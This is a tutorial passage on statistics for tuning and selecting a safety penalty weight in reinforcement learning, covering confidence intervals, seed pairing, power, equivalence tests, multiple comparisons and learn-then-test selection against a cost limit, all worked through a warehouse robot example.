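The team can't know these figures before it starts, so it would run perhaps five seeds at each weight and use the results to plan the rest. It should then run more than the formula suggests, because a standard deviation from five runs is often too low. In one example from Colas and colleagues, a comparison of two methods appeared to need only seven runs of each but actually needed 17.

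The plan also has to set the final number of runs in advance. If a team keeps adding seeds until the interval drops below 25, each new run is another opportunity for that to happen by chance, and the 95% interval will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

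## Judging whether one value is better than another

With ten runs at each weight, the warehouse robot earned a mean return of 24.6 at λ = 0.2 and 23.4 at λ = 0.4, a difference of 1.2. If both weights had the same expected return, the two means would still differ by about 1.1 on average, so a difference of 1.2 could easily be due to chance.

### The interval of the difference

Checking whether the 95% intervals around two means overlap is a common way to compare them, but it is stricter than necessary. Here the intervals run from 22.5 to 26.7 and from 21.3 to 25.5, so they overlap heavily. They would separate only if the means differed by more than the sum of both margins, 2.15 + 2.15 = 4.3. That allows for one mean being too high by its full margin while the other is too low by its full margin, and both rarely happen at once.

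Independent errors add as squares, so the standard error of the difference is

√(3²/10 + 3²/10) = 1.34

Welch's method multiplies this by a t multiplier, here 2.10, which gives

1.2 ± 2.10 × 1.34 = 1.2 ± 2.8

or −1.6 to 4.0. The data are consistent with λ = 0.2 being 4 points better and with it being 1.6 points worse.

If the true difference were 4, the interval of the difference would have about an 80% chance of excluding zero, but the two separate intervals would have only about a 45% chance of not overlapping. Patterson and colleagues call the overlap check a low-powered test for this reason. The difference is very probably real if the intervals don't overlap, but overlap is inconclusive.

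Some readers make the opposite mistake and check whether one mean lies outside the other's interval. With ten runs per value, this happens about 14% of the time when the two values perform equally well, instead of the intended 5%.

Welch's method also works when the spreads differ, as they usually do for cost. The multiplier comes from the t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, where

ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [ (s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1) ]

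and s and n are each value's standard deviation and number of runs. For the robot's cost, the standard deviations are 5 and 4, ν is about 17 and the multiplier is 2.11. The difference in mean cost is 4, with an interval from −0.3 to 8.3. Ten runs per weight therefore don't quite establish that doubling the penalty lowered the cost, although theory gives good reason to expect it.

### Pairing runs by seed

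A team can sometimes narrow the interval without more training by using the same seeds at both weights and analysing the difference within each seed. If seed 7 happens to produce an unlucky start at both weights, the bad luck cancels in the subtraction. With n seeds, the variance of the mean difference is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the two weights' results across seeds. For the robot, with a standard deviation of 3 at both weights and ten shared seeds, the 95% interval depends on ρ like this:

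| Correlation across seeds | Margin | Interval for a difference of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | ± 3.5 | −2.3 to 4.7 |
| 0 | ± 3.0 | −1.8 to 4.2 |
| 0.5 | ± 2.1 | −0.9 to 3.3 |
| 0.9 | ± 1.0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| Not paired | ± 2.8 | −1.6 to 4.0 |

At a correlation of 0.9 between paired runs, the same 20 runs would have been enough to conclude that λ = 0.2 earns more. At a correlation of zero, pairing slightly widens the interval, because ten differences leave only 9 degrees of freedom, while the unpaired analysis has 18. Pairing is expected to narrow the interval only when the correlation is above about 0.14.

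In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained a government policy to set taxes in a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without the power to pay a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. When the government's goal combined output and equality, the correlation between paired runs was 0.993 for output per person and 0.963 for wealth inequality. The payment lowered inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The paired confidence interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027. An unpaired analysis of the same 44 runs gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero and so leaves the direction of the effect uncertain.

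Sharma's explanation is that the seed largely determines which of a few fiscal regimes training settles into, and adding the payment then shifts the result slightly within that regime. A penalty weight could have a similar effect if the seed determines whether a robot learns to use clear aisles or squeeze between shelves, and a modest change in λ only adjusts how it does so. The correlation would probably be weaker between weights that are far apart, because they can push training into different regimes.

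Pairing runs by seed may also help little in robotics. Tetteh and Fleming got very different costs from two trainings with seed 456 and the same settings, so a seed's result at one weight is unlikely to predict its result at another.

Pairing runs by seed removes only the randomness that the seed controls. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed robot-arm policy in simulation, using a seed that set the scene but not the policy's random choices. Across four tasks, 39% to 60% of seeds gave a mix of successes and failures over three attempts at the same scene. When they also seeded the policy's choices, each of 100 scenes had the same outcome in all three repeats.

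Two agents with the same seed can still face different conditions if each program uses one random number generator for both the agent and the environment. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents whose networks differ in size. The larger network uses more random numbers for its initial parameters, so the two programs are at different points in the sequence when the simulator draws a starting position, and the agents start in different places. Separate generators for the agent and the environment prevent this. Changing λ doesn't change the network's size, but two robots whose episodes end at different times will soon draw different warehouse layouts from a shared generator.

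Splitting a run partway through gives the closest match. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid of rooms for 500 episodes, saved everything, including the state of the random number generator, and continued each run along two branches, one with some added random exploration. For agents with a single sub-policy, the added exploration reduced the expected number of steps to the goal from 306.7 to 55.4 and helped on all 350 seeds. For agents with eight sub-policies, it was slightly harmful, adding 3.9 steps (interval 2.1 to 5.7), an effect that would be hard to see without pairing.

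A warehouse team could split runs the same way and continue each one at both 0.2 and 0.4. But that would measure the effect of changing the weight halfway through training, and a robot trained at 0.4 from the start might behave differently.

The team should decide whether to use a paired comparison before it sees the results. If it computes both the paired and unpaired intervals and publishes the narrower one, that interval will miss the true difference more than 5% of the time.

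### The smallest difference that matters

With enough runs, almost any two weights will show some difference, because it would be odd for two training recipes to have exactly the same mean. The team therefore has to decide how large a difference would change its choice. Suppose that the warehouse manager would not notice a change of less than 2.0 points of return, about 8% of the robot's deliveries. The smallest difference that matters is then 2.0, and the interval for λ = 0.2 minus λ = 0.4 leads to one of four verdicts:

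| Verdict on λ = 0.2 | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The 90% interval lies between −2 and 2 | −0.6 to 1.6 |
| Better | Not equivalent, and the 95% interval lies above 0 | 0.5 to 4.5 |
| Worse | Not equivalent, and the 95% interval lies below 0 | −4.5 to −0.5 |
| Undecided | Anything else | −1.6 to 4.0 |

Under this rule, an interval from 0.3 to 1.5 counts as equivalent because the difference, though real, is too small to notice in the warehouse. "Better" means that λ = 0.2 is ahead, possibly by less than 2 points. To show a lead of more than 2 points, the whole interval would have to lie above 2, which usually takes many more runs.

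The measured interval, −1.6 to 4.0, leaves the comparison undecided, and a team should report it as undecided. "No significant difference" is true, but readers tend to take it as "no difference", when the interval includes a gap twice as large as the one that matters. A comparison can remain undecided even after many runs. In one of Liu and Jing's comparisons, with 50 seeds, a change to the agent had an estimated effect of −29% on the number of steps, with an interval from −59% to +20%.

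The equivalence margin should be based on how the robot will be used, not on the noise in the experiment. Sheng and colleagues set theirs at 5 percentage points of success, based on an early estimate of how much success rates varied between repeated rounds of testing, but the rates in eleven later rounds with identical code spanned 14.5 points. The margin was also 37% of the only effect they detected on a single task, so they warn that "equivalent" in their results means indistinguishable at the benchmark's resolution, not the same. A margin based on noise also rewards sloppy work, because a noisier experiment would get a wider margin.

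### How many seeds a comparison takes

Power is the chance that an experiment detects a difference of a given size. For a true difference of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 3, the chance that the 95% interval excludes zero is:

| Seeds per value | Power |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 36 | 80% |
| 50 | 91% |

The team's ten seeds would have missed a difference that matters about 70% of the time. A rough formula for 80% power is

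n = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

plus about one run. For the robot this is 2 × (2.8 × 3 / 2)² ≈ 35, so about 36 seeds per value. Detecting a difference of 1.0 would take about 142 per value.

Published work often uses far fewer runs. In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) looked at 18 papers from a 2022 machine-learning conference that used a popular set of simulated robots. Eleven used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten.

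Low power also leads teams to overstate the differences they detect. With ten seeds, the interval excludes zero only if the measured difference is at least about 2.8. If the true difference is 2.0, teams that detect it will therefore overstate it by roughly 40% or more.

Colas and colleagues used a simulated running robot to compare a method that explores by adding noise to its actions with one that adds noise to the network's parameters. Five runs of each gave mean scores of 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test did not detect a difference. Their power calculation showed that if the true difference were as large as the measured one, the test would miss it 51% of the time with five runs of each method and 19% of the time with ten. When they used ten runs of each, the difference was clear.

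That example takes the difference from the pilot runs, which is risky because a pilot that overestimates the difference by chance makes the main experiment look easier than it is. It is safer to take only the standard deviation from the pilot and use the smallest difference that matters as the target.

### Showing that two values are equivalent

Equivalence needs its own test because a comparison with too few seeds, such as two, can easily miss a real difference. The usual method is two one-sided tests, which together must rule out both that λ = 0.2 is at least 2 points better and that it is at least 2 points worse. If each test has a 5% error rate, passing both is the same as having the 90% confidence interval for the difference lie between −2 and 2. The interval is 90% because it leaves 5% in each tail. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true difference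 can't be above 2 and below −2 at once.

Ten seeds per value are not enough here. The 90% margin would be about 2.3, so even two identical means would fail the equivalence test unless the runs were unusually consistent. The team has 50 of its 100 budgeted runs left. With 25 runs per value, it would have a 64% chance of detecting a difference of 2.0, but only about a 50% chance of showing that the weights are equivalent if they were in fact equal.

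Suppose the team finds the computing time for 40 fresh seeds at each weight, and the difference comes out at 0.5. The standard error is 3 × √(2/40) = 0.67, the 90% multiplier is 1.66, and the interval is

0.5 ± 1.1

or −0.6 to 1.6. It lies inside the margin, so the two weights are equivalent in return, and the team is free to choose between them on cost.

Sheng and colleagues show how an equivalence claim can fail in practice. They compared a learned program that corrects a stalled robot arm with a short script that moves the arm back to where it was 120 steps earlier. The script did about as well in two rounds of testing, but the 90% interval for the difference did not consistently stay within 5 points, so they report "no difference detected" rather than equivalence. There is still good reason to prefer the script, because it is simpler and the learned program has shown no advantage.

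### Comparing more than two values

Five weights make ten pairs. If all five had the same mean return and the team checked every pair with a 95% interval, it would find at least one false difference about 29% of the time. (Ten independent comparisons would give 40%, but these pairs share data.) Checking cost as well as return adds ten more comparisons, each of which could show a false difference.

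The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With ten pairs, each comparison is allowed a 0.5% error rate instead of 5%, so each interval is widened to 99.5% confidence and the robot's margin grows from 2.8 to 4.3. By coincidence, this is as strict as requiring the two separate intervals not to overlap.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and can detect more differences. It uses p-values, which are the probability of measuring a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two values truly performed equally well. For the robot's 1.2-point difference, the p-value is 0.38. If three comparisons have p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040, Bonferroni requires each to be below 0.05 / 3 = 0.017, so only the smallest passes. Holm's method compares them in order, from smallest to largest, with limits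 of 0.05 / 3 = 0.017, 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 and 0.05, and stops at the first failure. In this example, all three pass.

Correcting for multiple comparisons widens intervals, which makes it harder to show either a difference or equivalence. Sheng and colleagues made no correction, but they say that with one, their main effect would survive, several marginal differences would lose significance, and their equivalence verdicts would be at risk.

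Making fewer comparisons is often better. The weights 0.05 and 0.1 have mean costs above the limit, so their returns don't matter, and three candidates remain. The team only needs to find which of these could be the best, so it can drop every weight whose mean return is too far below the highest. This would drop the true best by mistake only if one of the other two beat it by more than the cutoff through luck. Allowing a 2.5% chance for each of those two events gives a cutoff of 2.8 points. The team therefore drops 0.8, which is 8.6 points behind the highest, and keeps 0.4, which is 1.2 points behind.

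#### How often a full ranking is wrong

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* measured how often a full ranking goes wrong. Its experimenters ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting on six small tasks and took the resulting order as the truth. They then drew smaller samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 studies, each of which tuned the four algorithms and ranked them. These are the shares of studies with a wrong order:

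| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Averaged over the tasks, the error rate was 27% with three runs, 14% with ten and 9% with thirty. But three runs on Cartpole gave a lower error rate than thirty on Acrobot, so no single number of seeds is right for every problem.

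The table counts any swap as an error, even between two algorithms with almost the same score. A team that treats such scores as ties would avoid some of these errors. The simulated studies also had to tune each algorithm before ranking it, which adds mistakes that a comparison of fixed penalty weights wouldn't have. On the other hand, neighbouring penalty weights are probably more alike than four different algorithms. Eimer and colleagues found that adjacent settings had overlapping results in most cases.

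### Why the winner looks too good

When average returns are noisy, the weight with the highest average usually ranks first partly by luck. Suppose five weights have the same true mean return, with a standard deviation of 3 across seeds. With ten seeds per weight, the standard error of each average is 3 / √10 = 0.95. The highest of the five averages is expected to exceed the true mean by 1.16 standard errors, or about 1.1 points.

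| Equal values compared | Seeds per value | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 4 | 2.9 |

The last row is the widest plan the team considered for its 100 runs. In a real sweep the values differ and the bias is smaller, because a clearly inferior weight like 0.8 is unlikely to win by luck. For the robot, the realistic choice is between 0.2 and 0.4, so the first row is the best guide.

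Selection affects cost in the same way. If a weight has a true mean cost of 26 and a standard deviation of 5 across runs, its ten-run average falls below the limit of 25 about a quarter of the time, and whenever it does, the measured cost is too low.

Fresh seeds remove the bias from the estimate. Sheng and colleagues measured an average gain of 6.9 points on their development scenes, but 3.9 when they tested the same configuration on new scenes with five times as many episodes. On the one task where their corrector helped, it succeeded on 63.5% of the episodes that had failed without it, but 43.2% of those failures also succeeded when they ran the original policy again. Retrying only failed episodes will show an improvement even if the policy hasn't changed, because some of the failures were bad luck.

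A team that can't do new runs can still check how stable its choice is. Patterson and colleagues suggest resampling the runs at every setting, picking the winner, and repeating this many times. For the robot, λ = 0.4 would beat λ = 0.2 in about one resample out of six. The winner's average in each resample is still biased upward, because it is the highest of several noisy averages, but the share of resamples each setting wins shows how much the choice depends on particular runs.

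#### An effect that came from one seed

Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *LocusRL*, give an example of an early result that did not last. They trained a language model to play Connect Four and tested whether an extra reward for good moves during training helped. Over three seeds, the extra reward appeared to lower the win rate by 5.6 percentage points, with 65 wins in 180 games compared with 75 in 180 without it.

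The whole deficit came from the first seed, where the program lost ten more games with the extra reward. The other two seeds showed no difference. The ten lost games were identical. In each, the program proposed a move in a full column, fell back on a default move, and missed an immediate win. An interval computed from the three seeds would have run from about −29 to +18 points, so the result was inconclusive.

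They then trained seven more seeds. Results were better with the extra reward in two, worse in two and tied in three. The differences ranged from −17.2 to +16.7 points, with a mean of −0.24. These results removed the evidence that the extra reward does harm, but Luan and colleagues rightly caution that the small mean does not establish a negligible effect. The results are so scattered that the 95% interval for the seven seeds extends at least 9 points in each direction.

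### Tests with stated power or intervals

Researchers disagree about how to report a comparison. Colas and colleagues recommend a significance test, which declares a difference when the p-value is below a set level such as 0.05. They also recommend setting the level below 0.05 to allow for data that are not normally distributed, correcting for multiple comparisons, and running somewhat more seeds than the power calculation gives. Sigaud gives similar advice in the university course slides *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning* and suggests at least 15 seeds whenever possible.

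Testing fixes the rule before the results come in, which is a reason to prefer it to judging plots by eye, but both methods can find differences that aren't there. Colas and colleagues plotted two algorithms with five seeds each, and one looked clearly better, but both were the same program. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had already split ten runs of a single configuration into two groups of five and found learning curves that looked like the work of different methods. That comparison gave a p-value of 0.0016.

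Agarwal and colleagues instead favour reporting the size of the effect with an interval. Patterson and colleagues lean the same way for comparing two algorithms. They point out that with enough runs a test will detect a difference too small to matter, whereas an interval shows its size. They also warn that people misread p-values as the error rate of the test. Sigaud's slides, for instance, define the p-value as the risk of wrongly finding a difference. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations in which, under sensible assumptions, as many as 26% of results with a p-value of 0.05 were false.

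How many detected differences are false depends on power and on how often real differences occur. Suppose a team makes 100 comparisons at the 5% level, and half of them involve a real difference. The 50 comparisons without one produce 2.5 false alarms. With 30% power the other 50 produce 15 true findings, so 2.5 out of 17.5 findings, or 14%, are false. The same calculation for other cases gives:

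| Comparisons with a real difference | False findings at 30% power | False findings at 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 14% | 6% |
| One in ten | 60% | 36% |

This strongly supports Colas and colleagues' insistence on power, since low power makes both positive and negative results less trustworthy. It doesn't justify reporting only a p-value, because the 95% interval of the difference excludes zero exactly when Welch's p-value is below 0.05 and also gives the size of the difference. For a penalty weight, the most useful practice is to plan the number of seeds with a power calculation and report the interval next to the smallest difference that matters.

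### Adding seeds until a result appears

Running more seeds after an undecided result and then testing again raises the false alarm rate, just as it does when a team tests a mean cost against the limit. If two weights perform equally well and a team checks the 95% interval after each of five equal batches of seeds, stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero, it will find a false difference about 14% of the time. The rate is 19% with ten batches and approaches 100% if the number of batches has no limit.

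A team can avoid this problem and still look at the results more than once. It can decide in advance to look twice, say after 15 and 40 seeds per value, and use a 97.5% interval each time, which keeps the total error within 5%. It can also treat the first runs as a pilot and judge the values only on a fixed number of new runs, as the warehouse team did with its 40 fresh seeds. Stopping when the interval is narrow enough, whether or not it includes zero, does much less harm than stopping when it excludes zero.

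*AdaStop*, the method that Mathieu and colleagues propose, saves runs when the difference is large. The team sets the batch size, the maximum number of batches and the total error rate in advance, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Train one batch at each value, for example five runs.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that each result is assigned at random to one value or the other, and recompute the difference between the groups. Repeat this for all possible shuffles, or for about 10,000 random ones.
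3. Declare a difference if the real one is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. With six batches planned and a total error of 5%, each look can use up about 0.8%.
4. Otherwise train another batch and repeat, shuffling within each batch, until the planned batches run out.

At the first look, the method declares a difference only if every run at one value beats every run at the other, because ten results can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and 0.8% of 126 is about one. Later looks can detect smaller gaps because there are many more ways to shuffle the results. When comparing several values, the method tests the largest difference first and then the smaller ones, much as Holm's method does.

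Mathieu and colleagues tried a sequential test on existing results for two standard algorithms controlling a simulated running robot. With up to five batches of four runs, it detected the difference between the algorithms 82% of the time and used about 12 runs per algorithm on average. Fixed-size tests need 15 runs per algorithm for 80% power on the same data, so the sequential test used about a fifth fewer.

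The method saves fewer runs when two values are close. In a comparison of four algorithms on five simulated robots, the pairs that used the full 30 runs were the ones in which no difference was detected. Comparing 0.2 with 0.4 would probably also use every run without detecting a difference. Failing to detect a difference by the last batch isn't evidence of equivalence, so the team would still need to check the 90% interval against its margin.

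Shuffling labels tests whether two sets of results have the same distribution, not just the same mean, so it can signal a difference when the means are equal. In simulations with equal means but differently shaped distributions, the false alarm rate rose from the intended 5% to almost 10%, and to 20% when one of the two algorithms did well only in rare runs. This problem is more likely with penalty weights than with most settings because a heavier penalty often changes the spread of the results as well as their mean, as it does for the warehouse robot's cost. Mathieu and colleagues advise planning for at least 30 runs per value in total, since the comparison of means becomes more accurate with more runs.

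## Choosing the value to deploy

Among the weights with a measured mean cost below 25, λ = 0.2 has the highest return, but installing a robot trained at 0.2 for that reason alone would be risky. A measured mean just below the limit is weak evidence that a weight is safe, and the more weights the warehouse team tries, the more likely it is that an unsafe one measures below the limit by chance. It is safer to first keep only the weights that the team's runs show to meet the limit, allowing for noise and the number of weights tested, and then choose among those by return, cost or anything else the team values.

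*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a general method for the first step. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) develops it at book length.

### Testing every weight against the limit

Learn-then-test treats each candidate as unsafe until there is enough evidence against this. For a penalty weight, the null hypothesis is that the true mean cost is above 25. The p-value measures how surprising the runs would be if that hypothesis were true. For any level u, an unsafe weight has a probability of at most u of getting a p-value of u or less. A team that accepts a weight only when p ≤ 0.05 will therefore accept a given unsafe weight at most 5% of the time.

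At λ = 0.2, the mean cost is (25 − 22) / (5 / √10) = 1.90 standard errors below the limit, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.045 under the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. An upper confidence bound leads to the same conclusion, because the bound equals the limit when its error rate equals the p-value. At an error rate of 5%, the bound is 22 + 1.83 × 1.58 = 24.9. The two-sided 95% interval reached 25.6 because half of its 5% error rate allows for the true cost being below the interval, which would not be a safety problem.

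With several weights to test, learn-then-test limits the chance of accepting any unsafe weight at all, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. For five weights, the Bonferroni correction tests each one at 1%, which raises the multiplier from 1.83 to 2.82:

| Penalty weight λ | Mean cost | p-value | Bound at 1% error | Bonferroni | Bound at 5% error | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
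| 0.8 | 6 | under 0.0001 | 8.7 | Accept | 7.7 | Accept |
| 0.4 | 18 | 0.0002 | 21.6 | Accept | 20.3 | Accept |
| 0.2 | 22 | 0.045 | 26.5 | Do not accept | 24.9 | Accept |
| 0.1 | 31 | 0.99 | 37.2 | Do not accept | 35.1 | Stop |
| 0.05 | 48 | 1.00 | 55.1 | Do not accept | | Not tested |

The penalty weights 0.4 and 0.8 pass with the Bonferroni correction. A weight of 0.2 fails, and it would also fail with Holm's method, because its p-value is the third-smallest of five and would have to be below 0.05 / 3 = 0.017.

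The 5% error rate covers all the accepted weights together, so the team can use the same runs to choose among them without weakening the safety guarantee. This holds only if the team fixed the list of weights before the runs. A weight it added after seeing the curve needs its own runs and a share of the error rate. The team still needs fresh seeds for an unbiased estimate of the chosen weight's return.

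Some teams have several limits, for example one on shelf contacts and one on passing too close to workers. Angelopoulos and colleagues give each weight the largest of its p-values across the limits, so a weight passes only if it passes on every limit. Having several limits requires no further correction.

### Testing in a fixed order

The last two columns of the table come from a procedure that can accept more weights. The team orders the weights from most to least likely to be safe, tests each in turn at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Starting from the heaviest weight, the team accepts 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, then stops when 0.1 fails.

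The team can test several weights at 5% each without a correction because testing stops at the first weight that fails its test. To accept any unsafe weight, the team would have to accept the first unsafe one on the list. The chance of that is at most 5%, however long the list is.

The argument fails if the team uses the test data to choose the order. Suppose that five weights had true mean costs barely above the limit and the team sorted them by measured cost. It would then test the weight with the lowest measured cost first, and would accept that weight about 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of the time. Ordering the weights from heaviest to lightest needs no data, because with ideal training a heavier weight cannot raise the cost.

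If the team tests the weights in a bad order, the guarantee still holds, but the team may not accept any weight. A team that started at 0.1 would stop immediately. If training were unstable at 0.8 and that weight failed, the team would never test 0.4. To reduce this risk, Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points that share the error rate. If the team started at both 0.8 and 0.4 with 2.5% each, it could still test 0.4 after a failure at 0.8, but the bound at 0.2 would rise to 25.6 and that weight would fail.

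Farzaneh and Simeone tested the method on a scheduler that divides a mobile network's capacity among its users. They trained one policy for each of 256 combinations of four reward weights, which control the emphasis on things like waiting time and fairness. The mean packet delay had to be at most 10 milliseconds. They split recorded episodes at random 100 times, choosing a combination on one part and checking it on the other. The combination with the lowest measured delay exceeded the limit in 66% of the splits, while the one chosen by learn-then-test with Bonferroni, at a permitted error rate of 20%, never did.

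The comparison probably overstates the test's advantage. With equal numbers of episodes, the combination with the lowest measured delay also has the smallest p-value, so whenever the test accepted any combination, it accepted that one. If that combination was unsafe in 66% of splits and the test accepts an unsafe one in at most 20%, the test must have accepted nothing in at least 46% of splits. Much of its low error rate would then come from accepting nothing, which is right when the evidence is weak but leaves the operator without a scheduler.

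### What ten runs can guarantee

The robot's p-values assume that costs follow a bell curve across runs. Learn-then-test does not need this assumption in general. For losses between 0 and 1, Farzaneh and Simeone use a p-value that is valid for any distribution:

p = exp(−2n(α − r)²)

Here n is the number of independent measurements, α is the limit, r is the measured mean, and p is 1 if r is above α. If an episode can contain at most 500 unsafe events, dividing by 500 scales the limit to 0.05 and the mean cost at λ = 0.4 to 0.036. With ten runs, the formula gives p = 0.996. Reaching p = 0.05 would take about 7,600 runs.

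Sharper formulas exist, but none can account for rare failures that never appear in the sample. If 5% of trainings produced a robot with a cost of 500, those robots alone would raise the mean cost to at least 25, and ten runs would miss all of them 60% of the time. Assuming a bell curve means assuming that such robots don't occur. For losses without an upper limit, Angelopoulos and colleagues offer only approximate p-values, which become accurate as the sample grows. The team should therefore look at the individual costs before relying on the table. The ten costs at λ = 0.2 range from 15 to 31 with no gap, so they show no sign of trouble. Separate clusters like those in Tetteh and Fleming's driving results would rule out this test.

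The acceptance of 0.2 is the most fragile result in the table, since its bound is only 0.1 below the limit. If one more of the ten robots had performed poorly on safety, 0.2 could have been rejected.

The guarantee also covers only the quantity that the team tested, here the mean over trainings. If the requirement were that at most 5% of policies exceed 25, the team could apply the same procedure to an upper bound on the 95% quantile. For ten runs from a normal distribution, this bound is the mean plus 2.91 standard deviations, or 14.7 at λ = 0.8 and 29.6 at λ = 0.4, so only 0.8 would pass. When Farzaneh and Simeone tuned their scheduler by testing the mean, the combination they chose kept the average delay under 10 milliseconds but not the 90% quantile of delay. Testing that quantile instead gave a combination that kept both under the limit.

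### Choosing among the weights that pass

The team chooses λ = 0.4. Three weights (0.2, 0.4 and 0.8) pass when tested in the fixed order, but the return at 0.8 is 16, far below the other two. The 40 fresh seeds at each of 0.2 and 0.4 showed that their returns are equivalent within 2 points, so the team can choose between them on cost. If the fresh runs repeat the sweep's costs, the cost at 0.4 is clearly lower, by 4, with an interval from 2.0 to 6.0. Fewer individual policies also exceed the limit at 0.4, about 4% compared with 27% at 0.2.

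This second step needs its own justification because both weights already meet the requirement. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) makes the same distinction for a penalty in the score used to choose which version of a classifier to keep. Any penalty above a calculable minimum guarantees that correct predictions score better than wrong ones, and an earlier published penalty was two to four times that minimum. Raising the penalty further is a separate trade-off. In the paper's ten-class experiments, larger penalties seemed to select better classifiers, but the improvement was not distinguishable from noise. Raising the robot's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 has better support, since it produces a measured reduction in cost with no loss of return large enough to matter in the warehouse.

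The middle of a plateau is also a better choice than its edge. A weight of 0.2 is close to the unsafe side, since mean cost crosses the limit at about 0.16. But 0.4 is the last tested weight before return drops by 7.4, and the drop could begin anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. A few runs at 0.57, halfway between them on a log scale, would help narrow that range. If return has dropped sharply by 0.57, 0.28 would be a better choice, once the team has tested it on fresh seeds. If return is still above 22, the team can keep 0.4.

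A middle value is not always on a plateau. Wagner and colleagues tried settings between 0.6 and 0.9 for a parameter that balances safety against reward, and used 0.75 on every task. In their tests, reward and cost changed roughly linearly across that range, so the middle setting was a compromise between the two and gave no special protection against error.

### A rule that puts return first

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, gives an example of a selection rule fixed in advance. Its policies adapt to a new task from the record of their own recent attempts, without further training. The weight comes in after training and makes costly actions less likely:

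new probability of action a ∝ old probability × exp(−λ × predicted cost of a)

The experimenters swept λ on training tasks. Among the values whose return was not clearly below the return at λ = 0, allowing two standard errors, they took the one with the lowest rate of episodes over budget. They then applied the chosen values to new tasks, with these results over three trained models:

| Task | Chosen λ | Return at λ = 0 | Return at chosen λ | Over budget at λ = 0 | Over budget at chosen λ |
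|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal on a grid | 0.3 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 20.9% | 19.0% |
| Point robot driving to a goal | 1 | 0.156 | 0.150 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Car driving to a goal | 0.3 | 0.506 | 0.484 | 20.1% | 18.7% |
| Two-legged runner | 0.3 | 220.9 | 220.8 | 18.2% | 18.0% |
| Four-legged walker | 10 | 289.0 | 274.4 | 21.0% | 17.4% |

The over-budget rate fell on every task, though by only 0.2 percentage points on two of them, and return fell by no more than about 5%. Choosing the highest mean return would have led to a λ at or near zero, because heavier weights lowered return on all five tasks in the sweep. The rule therefore produced slightly safer policies than that choice would have, but it does not require any particular level of safety.

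The choice of rule matters in the warehouse example. If the unpenalised return of 28 also comes from ten seeds with a standard deviation of 3, two standard errors of the difference between two mean returns are 2.7 points, so returns down to 25.3 are not clearly lower than 28.

| Rule | Weight chosen | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean return | 0.05 | 48 |
| Lowest cost among returns not clearly below 28 | 0.1 | 31 |
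| Highest mean return among measured costs below 25 | 0.2 | 22 |
| Test against the limit, then lowest cost among equivalent returns | 0.4 | 18 |

The first two rules pick weights that break the limit, so they suit only tasks where safety is a preference.

Another weakness of "not clearly below" is that its meaning depends on the number of seeds. With the same means but three seeds per weight, two standard errors would be 4.9 points and the second rule would choose 0.4. With a hundred seeds per weight, two standard errors would be 0.85 points and the rule would choose 0.05, so more data would lead the team to a less safe robot. Replacing two standard errors with the smallest difference that matters removes this dependence.

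### The training recipe and the trained policy

How much evidence a team can collect depends on whether the setting takes effect before or after training. For example, a robot might stop whenever its estimate of collision risk exceeds a threshold. Changing the threshold does not change the network, so the team can test many thresholds on one trained policy, and each test episode is a separate piece of evidence.

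Angelopoulos and colleagues tested 1,001 thresholds for a program that labels the objects in photographs, using one trained network and 4,000 images. A Bonferroni correction would have divided their total error rate of 0.1 among the thresholds, leaving about 0.0001 for each. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order until one fails allows each test to use the full 0.1. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) describes the same procedure for recommendations. The procedure starts with lists short enough to be certain of meeting the limit on irrelevant items, then lengthens them until a test fails.

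If the robot may touch a shelf in at most 5% of episodes, and a threshold leads to 6 such episodes in 300, the exact binomial p-value is 0.007. That is strong evidence, and it takes hours of simulation at most. (The formula valid for any distribution gives 0.58 for the same data, so an exact test is worth using where one exists.)

A penalty weight acts during training, so each new data point requires another training run. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) covers only settings that an operator can change after training, but it notes that the statistics apply to training settings too. The calculation is the same, with training runs in place of episodes. The team learns about the training recipe, namely that policies trained at λ = 0.4 have a mean cost below 25.

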